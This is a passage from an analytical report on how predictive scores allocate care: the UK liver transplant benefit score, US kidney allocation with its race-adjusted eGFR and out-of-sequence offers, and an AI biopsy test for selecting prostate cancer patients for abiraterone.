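| | Age 30 | Age 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, without a transplant | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| **Gain over five years** | **1.3** | **2.2** |
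| Years lived in total, without a transplant | 6 | 2.5 |
| Years lived in total, with a transplant | 18 | 10 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **12** | **7.5** |

The older patient gets the offer because they gain more over five years, even though the younger patient gains more over a lifetime. The five-year limit leaves out 10.7 years of the younger patient's benefit and 5.3 years of the older patient's.

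It also makes the score behave much like a measure of need. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone's *M2* is close to 4.5 years. If *M2* were exactly 4.5 for everyone, the score would be 4.5 − *M1*, and patients would be ranked by how soon they would die without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because taking account of survival after surgery was supposed to be the main advantage over the old system.

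In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the developers that capping survival at five years underestimates what young adults gain, and that the proposal ignored the additional years lost when a younger person dies. The developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that, so the data that was easy to get determined what the model predicted, as it had with the US cost score.

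A 2024 study by some of the researchers who wrote the *Lancet* letter compared patients aged 60 or over with patients aged 25 to 49. It used the records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Both groups were equally ill by UKELD, the UK's standard measure of liver disease severity, with a median of 56. But the median benefit score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. Almost all of the difference came from the waiting-list model, which predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by only 26 days.

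The researchers also found that an older patient could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The US and European systems they used for comparison did not rank patients by age.

One criticism is that the score leaves out survival beyond five years. Another is that it may exaggerate how much sooner older people die on the waiting list, because the waiting-list data are thin and depend on whom surgeons chose to transplant. Counting more years would fix the first problem but might worsen the second, because the model would have to extrapolate even further.

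Supporters of the current ranking can point out that older people die sooner while waiting. The same researchers acknowledge that death rates on the list became equal across age groups after 2018, which means older patients had been at a disadvantage before. In the invented example, the 30-year-old also has a better chance of living long enough to receive another offer. A formula that compares getting this liver with never getting a transplant leaves out that chance. The argument is weaker if more urgent patients keep arriving, because the younger patient may then have to become desperately ill to get an offer. The statistics also don't determine how many years of a young person's future should outweigh an older person's immediate danger of death.

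The dispute became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had discovered the score by accident. Officials repeatedly told her the calculation would be too hard to understand. She then found a web calculator built by a team that included one of the score's critics, and saw how strongly the result depended on age. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

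That claim was too strong. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score and another 285 by other routes. Young adults can therefore reach the top of the ranking, but judging whether they had a fair chance would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were.

### What surgeons can refuse and what they can choose

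The score allocates only some livers. Patients who would die within days without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time, followed by several smaller groups, such as people who have certain childhood tumors or need more than one organ. If a liver can be split, children get the first chance at the smaller part. For the remaining adults, the software randomly sends 90 percent of livers to a list ranked by benefit and 10 percent to a list ranked by waiting time. The second list is for patients with variant syndromes, which are conditions such as unbearable itching that can justify a transplant even when blood tests suggest the patient will survive for years.

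When the score selects a patient, the patient's center has 45 minutes to respond. The surgeon can decline if the liver is a poor match or if using it seems riskier than waiting for another. But the center can accept the liver only for the patient named in the offer, even if the surgeon believes another patient on the same ward needs it more. If the center declines, the offer goes to the next person in the national order, who may be in a different city.

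Surgeons often refuse livers offered to their patients. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 69 patients who had 11 or more offers in the scheme's first seven and a half years, including one who had 34. If every center declines a liver in the normal order, the liver goes to a fast-track route, where the accepting center can choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant offered 2,006 livers from brain-dead donors this way, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them. About 2,400 livers went to patients selected by the benefit score, a little over a third of the UK's roughly 6,600 transplants from deceased donors in that period.

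Centers also choose who receives a liver donated after circulatory death, meaning that the donor died because their heart stopped. Doctors can use these livers to help patients whom the score ranks low, including younger ones, but by the policy's estimate the livers are about twice as likely to fail.

Refusals have become slightly more common since 2018, but the score is probably not the cause. Mehew and colleagues studied livers offered between 2016 and early 2020. After allowing for differences between donors, they found that the odds of a liver going unused rose by 24 percent for brain-dead donors once the scheme began, and by 27 percent for donors after circulatory death, for whom the offering rules had not changed.

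Doctors can legitimately affect a patient's rank by keeping the record up to date. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission*, the software uses the most recent results a center has sent. A patient who gets worse will therefore stay too low in the ranking until the center sends the new blood test results.

### Who can change the ranking, and who can join it

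Anything more than that is up to the Liver Advisory Group, which has re-estimated the models, removed a characteristic and placed a group of patients outside the score. In the 2022 update, being in the hospital was a significant predictor for patients without cancer, but in May 2023, after discussions in two of the committees that oversee the scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant set its effect to zero. People with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden, severe decline in someone who already has liver disease, now get offers ahead of everyone ranked by benefit.

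Monitoring has also caught a software mistake. In September 2019, an untested change released with new kidney and pancreas schemes altered how many patients appeared in the liver ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later.

Patients can't appeal against their rank. The National Appeals Panel, which the Liver Advisory Group set up in 2011, decides only whether a patient who doesn't meet the normal criteria can join the list. Each of the seven UK transplant centers has one vote, except the center making the appeal, and an adult's elective appeal needs four votes to succeed. The panel can accept someone who has a better than even chance of living five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. Without a transplant, the patient must also have a more than 9 percent risk of dying within a year, or a poor quality of life that treatment can't improve.

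From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals. It approved 128 and declined 19, and centers withdrew the other two. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90 percent of those were alive five years later, which suggests the panel approved suitable patients. The refusals can't be checked the same way, because none of the adults it turned down had a transplant after the appeal. Approved patients get no extra priority on the waiting list. Ten of the approved adults became too ill for surgery after joining the list, and two died waiting.

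The panel cannot help patients like Sarah Meredith, who are young, meet the normal criteria and rank low, because they have no grounds for taking a case to it. The committee could help them only by changing the rules for everyone.

### The review of 2025 and what has changed since

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme in 2024. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities welcomed the fall in deaths on the waiting list but asked for an independent review of how the score is calculated and a clear account of how much each characteristic counts. They wanted the five-year limit and the weight given to age to be reconsidered. They also asked whether the 2022 correction had helped cancer patients as intended, two and a half years after it took effect.

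Their other main request was for the score to count patients' quality of life while they wait. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often affects younger adults. Patients described years of exhaustion, repeated infections and being unable to work, and some had considered suicide. The score counts only survival, so suffering that doesn't shorten life adds nothing to a patient's priority. The charities concede that quality of life is hard to compare across diseases. Giving priority to people who suffer most while waiting would help these patients. But giving less weight to years lived with a disability after the transplant would penalize people whose disability a new liver can't cure.

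NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations at two webinars on September 23, 2025. In *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support invited patients to attend, and it later endorsed the recommendations meant to reduce its members' disadvantage. Late in 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant statisticians were still helping the committees evaluate and implement any changes the review required.

The rule changes published since then have not altered the score's formula or its five-year limit. The October 2025 policy allowed each adult center to handle four accepted livers at once, up from three, and relaxed the criteria for splitting a liver. In March 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), the policy on who can join the list, added details of a program evaluating transplants for severe alcohol-related hepatitis. In July 2026, Mehew and colleagues still described the score as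 the basis for ranking patients on the elective list.

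## The US kidney waiting list: a race adjustment and organs offered out of order

The US system for offering kidneys from deceased donors ranks patients mainly by how long they have waited, so it relies less on prediction than the UK liver score does. It has still failed patients, because an equation delayed when many Black patients' waiting time began to count, and because the organizations that distribute kidneys increasingly bypassed the ranking.

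The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include transplant hospitals and organ procurement organizations, writes the rules for ranking patients. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the network. About 90,000 people wait for a kidney each year (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026, *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*). When a donor's kidneys become available, software produces a numbered list of suitable patients, called the match run. Waiting time counts most, but children, patients near the donor and patients whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys also get priority.

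A separate score, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, rates each kidney from 0 to 100 percent, with higher numbers for kidneys likely to fail sooner. The rating determines which of four sets of ranking rules applies. One purpose is to give the kidneys that should last longest to the patients who are likely to live longest.

An adult's waiting time starts with regular dialysis, or earlier if kidney function falls to 20 milliliters per minute or below. An early start gives a patient a chance of a transplant before needing dialysis. Doctors usually estimate kidney function rather than measure it directly, using the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove.

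### How an equation delayed Black patients

The equation that many laboratories adopted after 2009 had the form

eGFR = *f*(creatinine, age, sex) × *r*

where eGFR is the estimated kidney function and *r* was 1.159 for Black patients and 1 for everyone else. A Black patient whose other data gave an estimate of 18 therefore received a result of 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, and missed the threshold of 20. A white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test qualified. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that race-based equations raised Black patients' results by about 16 to 18 percent.

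A Black patient qualified only when their unadjusted estimate fell to 17.3 (20/1.159). Someone losing two points of kidney function a year would wait about 16 months longer to qualify as a result. Until July 2022 the network allowed transplant programs to use the adjusted figure, and the listing process included no check for whether the race adjustment had kept a patient from qualifying for priority.

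The equation's developers included race because Black participants in their research had, on average, better measured kidney function than white participants with the same creatinine level. But that average was a poor guide to any one patient's kidney function, and the equation reduced ancestry to a yes-or-no entry. Unlike the US cost score, the equation used race as an input, and anyone could see this in the formula.

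In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers refitted the whole equation instead of deleting only the multiplier. On average, the new equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others, so choosing an equation also involves judging which errors do more harm.

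OPTN banned race-based estimates from July 27, 2022, but the ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the board unanimously approved a remedy in December 2022, effective January 5, 2023. Every kidney program had to search its list for Black patients who would have qualified sooner under a race-free calculation, then apply to have their waiting time corrected. The *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, set a deadline of January 3, 2024. Programs also had to notify all their listed patients before and after the review and attest that they had finished it.

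The American Kidney Fund reports that more than 21,000 people gained an average of just over a year and a half of waiting time, and that the policy led to about five more transplants among Black patients for every 1,000 listings. The transplant estimate comes from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes as quasi-experimental. The researchers did not randomize patients, so other changes in transplantation could account for part of the increase. Extra waiting time moves a patient ahead of others but does not add kidneys to the supply. The policy covered only people already on the list, so it could not help anyone who had died before the correction or whose doctor had never referred them.

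The donor score had its own race adjustment. It treated kidneys from Black donors and from donors with hepatitis C as likely to fail sooner, until the network removed both inputs on October 31, 2024. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the years before and after the change. Black donors' share of kidneys in the best category rose from 6.9 to 16.9 percent, and the share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 66.9 to 71.5 percent. But in the large middle category, with scores from 35 to 85 percent, the share of Black donors' kidneys transplanted fell from 78.9 to 72.6 percent.

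He and his colleagues suspect that some surgeons still discount these kidneys out of habit. Re-sorting could also explain some of the fall, because many of the kidneys that entered the middle category came from the worst one, where surgeons had transplanted only 37 percent of Black donors' kidneys. Adding them would lower the middle category's transplant rate even if no surgeon had changed their mind.

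### Why organizations skip patients

A doctor who overrode the race multiplier would have helped the patient, but overrides caused the harm in the network's other failure, in which organs were offered out of order.

The organizations responsible are the roughly 55 organ procurement organizations, each of which recovers organs in its own region and finds recipients for them. They are supposed to offer a kidney to patients in the order of the match run, through the hospitals where those patients are listed. Hospitals often refuse, and the kidney deteriorates on ice while further offers are made. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* reports that a quarter of transplanted kidneys had first been offered to at least 73 patients, and that some hospitals receive up to 700 offers a month.

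A procurement organization that fears losing a kidney may stop following the list and call a hospital it expects to accept. That hospital can then give the kidney to any suitable patient. The hospitals that were skipped may never learn that a kidney was available for their patients. The UK's fast-track route for livers, by contrast, opens only after every center has declined.

Yu and colleagues point to two sources of pressure. Regulators began judging procurement organizations partly by how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. Then, in March 2021, the network replaced regional boundaries with circles of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital, which brought more hospitals into each search. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious, because regulators hold transplant programs to very high survival standards, according to the American Society of Nephrology. A program that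 accepts a mediocre kidney risks its record, even if the patient would do better with that kidney than on dialysis.

In a letter to HRSA, OPTN (2024) acknowledged that it knew about skipping and defended it as sometimes necessary to get an organ transplanted. *Fixing a Mismatch* argues that skipping, used properly, saves kidneys that would otherwise go unused and shortens the wait for everyone. It proposes changing the rules so that older kidneys go quickly to older patients nearby, which would bring many of the placements now made by skipping into the official order.

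### How often it happened, and who received the kidneys

Yu and colleagues counted out-of-sequence transplants using the codes that organizations enter when they pass over a patient. Their data also allow a close comparison of transplants done in and out of sequence, because in thousands of cases one of a donor's kidneys went to a patient in the proper order and the other went out of order.

| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Cases where the donor's other kidney went in order | Median position on the list where skipping began in those cases |
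|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 |

The 2024 total was 22.6 percent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. Other counts vary with the codes they include. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) summarizes an earlier study that counted 2,927 cases in 2023, or 16 percent, but found a similarly steep rise.

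Organizations also started skipping patients on the list much sooner. People in the field commonly call a kidney hard to place once it has gone through 100 patients without being accepted. In at least three-quarters of the 2024 cases, skipping began before that point. The change is smaller when counted in hospitals. For the pairs in the table, organizations had typically tried 14 hospitals before they began skipping in 2020, compared with 10 in 2024.

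Within the pairs, the kidneys offered in list order went to patients at a median position of 9, and those offered out of order went to patients at a median position of 462. The patients who received kidneys out of order had spent less time on dialysis and were more often male, privately insured, and white or Asian.

| | Recipients in order | Recipients out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
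| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had started | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Some of this gap would exist without any favoritism, because the list ranks patients mainly by waiting time. Patients at position 462 will usually have waited less than those at position 9, even when every hospital in between has properly refused. The comparison shows that skipping moved kidneys away from the people who had waited longest, but not who would have received the second kidney if the organization had kept following the list. Skipping also weakened the race correction, since restored waiting time helps patients less when more than a fifth of kidneys bypass the ranking.

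Hospitals, like procurement organizations, pass over patients. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* describes regions where one hospital's patients fill the top of the list. The hospital can decline a kidney for its first patient and accept it for its fifth. Each patient passed over has a refusal on record, but the hospital has in effect chosen the recipient.

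### Whether skipping saves kidneys

The paired kidneys give little sign that those offered out of order were worse, which they should be if organizations skip patients only to rescue kidneys that nobody wants. Both kidneys in a pair came from the same donor, and a hospital had accepted one of them early in the normal process. More than a tenth of the pairs were in the best fifth of the donor score. Recipients of the out-of-order kidneys lived about as long as recipients of the others, and their transplants lasted about as long.

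In 2024, only 14.8 percent of the second kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first, although that hospital was the obvious candidate if the problem was finding a willing one. Over the whole period, second kidneys that went elsewhere traveled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same hospital.

The two kidneys in a pair can still differ. National data don't record damage to a single kidney, and a hospital that has taken one risky organ may not want another from the same donor. Of the out-of-order kidneys, 57.7 percent were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to implant. These reasons could justify some of the skipping, but they do not obviously explain why the number of such cases rose 17-fold in four years.

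The share of recovered kidneys that were never transplanted reached a record 27.9 percent in 2023, after three years of rapid growth in skipping. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* cites the fact that both rose together as evidence against the claim that skipping prevents waste. On its own, this proves little, because both would also rise if donors' kidneys were getting harder to place, and discards might have risen even more without skipping.

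A better test compares procurement organizations with each other. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, cites a study of changes between 2020 and 2023. The study found that organizations that increased their skipping did not reduce their discards any more than the rest. This is the strongest evidence against the defense, but it has a similar weakness. An organization may have skipped more because its kidneys had become harder to place, in which case skipping could have saved some organs even if the discard rate did not change.

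He and colleagues found that out-of-sequence transplants then fell from 20.2 percent in the year to October 2024 to 16.8 percent in the following year. The share of adult donors' kidneys that reached a patient rose from 69.7 to 72.0 percent. If skipping had been saving many kidneys from being discarded, that share should have fallen.

He and colleagues warn that several other things changed in the same two years. The network revised the donor score, and federal scrutiny increased. Organizations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys. If the ones they left behind were mostly poor, that alone would raise the share of recovered kidneys that were used. The number of transplants fell slightly. HealthDay's *Mistrust Fuels Drop in Deceased Organ Donations, Kidney Transplants* (2026) links the drop in donation to publicized cases in which teams prepared to recover organs from patients who still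 showed signs of life.

Skipping fell among good and middling kidneys but stayed at about 30 percent among the worst, those with donor scores from 86 to 100 percent, where the case for skipping patients to save a kidney is strongest. Skipping may therefore save some kidneys, but the discard data suggest that much of it was unnecessary and that organizations could cut back without causing the waste they had warned of.

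### Recorded reasons and federal review

Restoring waiting time also changed patients' places in the computed order. To do it, transplant programs had to show that each patient had qualified earlier, apply to the network and notify everyone on their lists. By contrast, a procurement organization skipped a patient by entering a code.

It was hard to tell from the codes why a patient lost an offer. In the match runs that Yu and colleagues examined, organizations had entered "offer not made due to expedited placement attempt" almost 13.8 million times. The count is so high because one decision can pass over thousands of names. Another million entries used "Other, specify" with a note containing a word such as "aggressive" or "expedited." HRSA said in May 2025 that use of the "Other" category had grown substantially since 2021. Counting only the standard codes would therefore have missed part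 of the increase in out-of-order offers.

On February 21, 2025, the federal agency HRSA (2025) wrote to the network about "potentially widespread non-compliance" and ordered a plan to fix it. Some procurement organizations had relied on a rule that allows exceptions to avoid wasting an organ. HRSA replied that only transplant hospitals can use the exception, and only when a particular organ would otherwise go to waste. The agency also objected to offers made by personal phone and text message, which it could not audit. In one case described in the letter, members of the network's own review committee worried about "organ diversion" because a procurement organization had sent many out-of-order organs to a local hospital that had business ties to the organization's chief executive.

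The same committee was supposed to review every out-of-sequence case, but by 2025 there were too many. HRSA told it to look first for organizations with high numbers of these cases or suspicious patterns, and to examine individual cases more closely when someone complained. Lynch, who headed HRSA's transplant branch, still rejected the network's idea of starting a review when the rate of "Other" codes passed a set threshold. Lynch considered any noncompliance unacceptable.

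An official fast route for kidneys at real risk would let organizations act quickly without breaking the rules. In May 2025 OPTN (2025) was considering criteria for such kidneys, including six hours on ice. HRSA objected that the existing system could not establish how long a kidney had been on ice when an organization first offered it out of order. An auditor therefore could not have checked whether the organization had invoked the criterion too early.

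On August 27, 2025, the health department launched a public dashboard that shows skipping by organization (*HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, Becker's Hospital Review). By January 2026, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency had also developed confidential compliance reports for all 55 procurement organizations. A working group had drafted a definition of an offer, a fast route for hard-to-place kidneys and a plan for enforcing the rules. The definition would require an electronic record of each offer, including offers of organs that are never transplanted. Without those records, a reviewer can't compare the kidneys that skipping saved from going unused with those that went unused anyway.

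OPTN (2026) reported in April that skipping had declined since 2025, but that parts of the plan were still in development or on hold, some because they needed new software. Procurement organizations remain under pressure. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported in October 2026 that a Florida judge had let a new federal rule for removing poor performers go ahead.

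## An AI test that selects men with prostate cancer for abiraterone

In May 2025 British researchers announced that an AI test could identify the quarter of men with high-risk prostate cancer who gain most from abiraterone, a hormone drug. NHS England, which funds specialized care in England, was then paying for the drug only if the cancer had spread. Donor organs are scarce, but a health service can buy as much of a drug as it is willing to pay for. Unlike an organ ranking, the test would affect care mostly by identifying men who can do without a treatment.

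The ArteraAI Prostate Test, made by the California company Artera, uses the biopsy a man has already had. According to Sectra's *ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay*, a vendor's listing of the European version, a laboratory scans the stained slides and a pathologist confirms the cancer. An algorithm then combines the images with the man's age, tumor stage and blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate. It estimates his long-term outcomes and whether he would benefit from certain treatments, including abiraterone.

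Artera trained its software on biopsies from earlier trials, in which researchers already knew whose cancer had spread. The training data for the version reviewed by US regulators included 1,133 men whose cancer had spread to distant organs and 931 who died of prostate cancer, with some men in both groups. Artera did not tell the software which tissue features mattered, so it found patterns that pathologists have no names for.

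### What abiraterone does and who pays for it

Prostate cancers need hormones such as testosterone to grow. Men with high-risk cancer that has not spread usually get radiotherapy and up to three years of androgen deprivation therapy, which lowers testosterone. Abiraterone lowers testosterone further by blocking enzymes that the body and the tumor use to make it. Men take the drug daily for two years with a steroid.

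The main evidence comes from STAMPEDE, a long-running UK program of randomized trials. In *Abiraterone acetate and prednisolone with or without enzalutamide for high-risk non-metastatic prostate*, Attard, Murphy and colleagues (2022) combined two STAMPEDE trials and found that adding abiraterone roughly halved the rate of metastasis or death. NHS England's *NHS to offer thousands of men life-extending prostate cancer drug* (2026) reports six-year survival rates of 86 percent with the drug and 77 percent without it.

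Abiraterone can cause high blood pressure and liver abnormalities, and it slightly raises the risk of diabetes and heart attacks. NHS England's *Clinical Commissioning Policy* (2026) calls for liver tests every two weeks for three months and then monthly, along with monthly checks of blood pressure, potassium and fluid retention.

Abiraterone has become cheap. The Institute of Cancer Research's *ASCO 2025* (2025), the press release about the AI test, reports that the drug has cost £77 a pack since its patent expired in 2022. If a pack lasts four weeks, two years of treatment costs about £2,000. One man quoted in the release had spent £20,000 buying it privately. Cancer Research UK's *Thousands more men in England offered abiraterone prostate cancer treatment* (2026) reports that in 2023 Scotland and Wales began offering it for cancers that had not spread.

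Nicholas James, who leads STAMPEDE, planned to use the AI result to persuade NHS England to fund abiraterone for a quarter of these men. In January 2026 NHS England instead agreed to fund it for everyone eligible, about 7,000 men a year, and credited savings from cheaper generic medicines. Its criteria do not include the AI test, and any doctor with the patient's file can check them. A newly diagnosed man qualifies if the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, or if he has at least two of three features: a tumor that has grown beyond the prostate, cells that look aggressive under the microscope (a Gleason score of 8 to 10), and a PSA of 40 or more.

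The test therefore doesn't limit who can get abiraterone in England, but its result could still influence whether a man who is entitled to the drug decides to take it.

### Prognostic and predictive markers

A prognostic marker identifies patients who are likely to do badly. A predictive marker identifies patients for whom a particular treatment works better. To tell them apart, researchers take a randomized trial and model the rate of bad outcomes as

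rate = baseline × exp(*aD* + *bM* + *cDM*)

where *D* is 1 for men who got the drug and 0 for the others, and *M* is 1 for men with a positive marker and 0 for the rest. The number *b* describes prognosis, or how much worse marker-positive men do without the drug. The drug multiplies the rate by exp(*a*) in marker-negative men and by exp(*a* + *c*) in marker-positive men. These multipliers are called hazard ratios, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the drug halves the rate. If *c* is zero, the drug has the same proportional effect in both groups and the marker is only prognostic. An interaction test asks how easily chance could produce the observed *c* if its true value were zero.

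Mendes, Dutey-Magni and colleagues applied such a test to Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells, in *Proliferation associates with greater sensitivity to androgen receptor pathway inhibition for metastatic* (2026). In STAMPEDE samples, Ki-67 was prognostic, and it also predicted a larger effect of abiraterone in men whose cancer had spread. The researchers found no interaction in men whose cancer had not spread.

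A purely prognostic marker can still help doctors choose patients, since a drug that cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion helps high-risk men most. But low-risk men also get some benefit, and labeling them "negative" in a report may suggest that they don't.

Artera has models trained specifically to predict benefit from a treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes one for short courses of androgen deprivation therapy. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker to Predict* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another for long courses. For abiraterone, the researchers reused a prognostic score and checked whether it also predicted benefit from the drug.

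### What the STAMPEDE samples showed

James presented the first results at a cancer conference in 2025. UroToday's *ASCO 2025* (2025) reports that the analysis covered 781 men on standard treatment and 555 who also received abiraterone, some with a second drug, enzalutamide. The researchers counted the top quarter of scores as positive.

Parker, Huang and colleagues published the full paper, *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy in Two STAMPEDE Phase 3*, in June 2026. They analyzed 1,137 men, of whom 268 (24 percent) tested positive. Among these men, abiraterone reduced the rate of metastasis or death by 53 percent (hazard ratio 0.47, 95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.70). Among the other 869, the estimated reduction was 17 percent (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.63 to 1.09). The test for a difference in effect between the two groups gave an interaction *P* value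 of 0.02.

Dividing 0.47 by 0.83 gives 0.57, which measures how much stronger the drug's proportional effect was in men who tested positive. The published intervals imply a range of roughly 0.35 to 0.93, where 1 would mean no difference. The drug probably works better in men who test positive, but the advantage could be small.

The 2025 press release instead gave figures for deaths within five years. They look quite different beside the paper's results for metastasis or death:

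| Outcome within five years | Group | Without abiraterone | With abiraterone | Absolute gain | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (press release) | Positive | 17% | 9% | 8 points | 0.53 |
| Death (press release) | Others | 7% | 4% | 3 points | 0.57 |
| Metastasis or death (2026 paper) | Positive | 38% | 19% | 19 points | 0.50 |
| Metastasis or death (2026 paper) | Others | 18% | 16% | 2 points | 0.89 |

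The release calls the first outcome "death," but it almost certainly means death from prostate cancer. Its figures imply that about 9.5 percent of men on standard treatment had died within five years, whereas NHS England's survival rate implies that 23 percent had died of any cause within six.

Abiraterone prevented nearly half of these deaths in both groups. Men who tested positive gained more because their risk without it was more than twice as high, which is the pattern a purely prognostic marker would produce. The release said the drug "almost halves the risk of death" for about a quarter of men, but its own figures show nearly the same reduction for the rest. It described their three-point gain as neither statistically nor clinically significant and concluded that they would do well on standard treatment alone. A nonsignificant result based on few deaths is weak evidence that a drug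 does nothing, and patients may disagree about whether saving three lives in a hundred is clinically significant.

The press figures don't disprove the claim that the test predicts benefit either. They are rounded, so the second ratio could be from 0.47 to 0.69, and they describe a single point in time. UroToday reports that the interaction was also significant for deaths from prostate cancer over the whole follow-up. OncoDaily's *STAMPEDE Updates* (2026) reports that the full paper found a similar pattern for these deaths and for overall survival, but not for time to distant metastasis. That exception is odd, because a drug that controls some cancers better should also delay their spread. There may have been too few metastases to show a difference.

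### How much benefit a quarter of the men would keep

In *Nicholas D. James, PhD, FRCP, MBBS, on Using AI to Identify Benefit* (The ASCO Post, 2025), James said that giving abiraterone to only a quarter of the men would preserve "almost all of the survival benefit." The preserved share appears smaller in the published results. Among 1,000 men, treating the 250 with positive results would prevent 250 × 0.08 = 20 prostate cancer deaths in five years, and treating the other 750 would prevent another 750 × 0.03 = 22.5. Restricting the drug to the first group would therefore lose about half the benefit. Measured by metastasis or death, it would lose about a quarter, because treatment would prevent 47.5 events in the first group and 15 in the second.

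If England had restricted the drug this way, about 5,200 of the nearly 7,000 men eligible each year would have gone without it. If that raised their risk of dying from prostate cancer within five years by three percentage points, about 160 more of them would die in that time. This estimate is rough because the three-point difference could be partly or wholly due to chance.

James argues that treatment should be restricted because standard therapy cures many of these men, so an extra drug can only harm them. In UroToday's *AI Model Identifies STAMPEDE Patients Needing Treatment Intensification* (2025), he said, "if you're not going to die of prostate cancer, you don't benefit." That is true of such men, but the test can't identify them with certainty. Seven percent of the men with lower scores who had standard treatment died of the disease within five years. Slower cancers may also kill later,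 and the median follow-up in the 2026 analysis was only 6.1 years. A five-year comparison can miss benefits that come late, as the UK liver score can.

Still, even by the press figures, taking abiraterone for two years would not prevent a death within the first five years for 97 of every 100 lower-scoring men. A man with heart disease or diabetes in the family might reasonably decline it. An estimate of his own benefit, with its uncertainty, would help him decide better than a positive or negative label.

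### How the researchers chose the cutoff

Artera's existing cutoffs classified 89 percent of the STAMPEDE men as high-risk, too many to help decide who should skip the drug, so the researchers looked for a different cutoff. UroToday reported that they ran an exploratory search for one that would optimize the benefit from treatment. James remembers it slightly differently. He says they tried splitting the men at the median and into quarters, then kept the split that best separated good from bad prognoses.

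Choosing the cutoff that maximizes the apparent difference in a drug's benefit between groups exaggerates the interaction, but choosing a cutoff by prognosis alone does not necessarily do so. A standard correction for trying three cutoffs would raise the *P* value from 0.02 to 0.06, above the conventional limit of 0.05. That correction is stricter than necessary here because the alternative cutoffs would put many of the men in the same groups.

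Parker and colleagues say the cutoff was previously established and the algorithm was locked, meaning nobody altered it for the study. OncoDaily adds that they specified their hypothesis and method before analyzing the outcomes. But the cutoff came from *External validation of a digital pathology based multimodal* (2025), a study of 3,167 STAMPEDE patients that drew on the same abiraterone trials. The cutoff has not yet been tested on new patients. James acknowledged that choosing it retrospectively was a limitation and said validation would be difficult because there are few comparable trials.

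The study has several strengths. STAMPEDE assigned treatment at random, so the men in each score group who got abiraterone should be comparable to those who didn't. The UK liver score, by contrast, had to rely on records of patients whom surgeons had selected. Among men who tested positive, the drug's effect was nearly the same whether or not the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, with hazard ratios of 0.48 and 0.45. Standard clinical risk factors alone did not identify which men benefited, and the researchers attributed 77.4 percent of the model's ability to identify them to the images.

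Artera helped fund the research, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Its chief medical officer, Timothy Showalter, said in the press release that the study reinforced the company's commitment to "rigorous clinical validation."

### What regulators reviewed

On July 31, 2025, the FDA authorized software called ArteraAI Prostate to estimate a man's 10-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer (FDA, 2025). The authorization does not cover predicting whether any drug will help him. The authorized version calculates its result from the images alone. Doctors can enter clinical data, but the software only prints them in the report.

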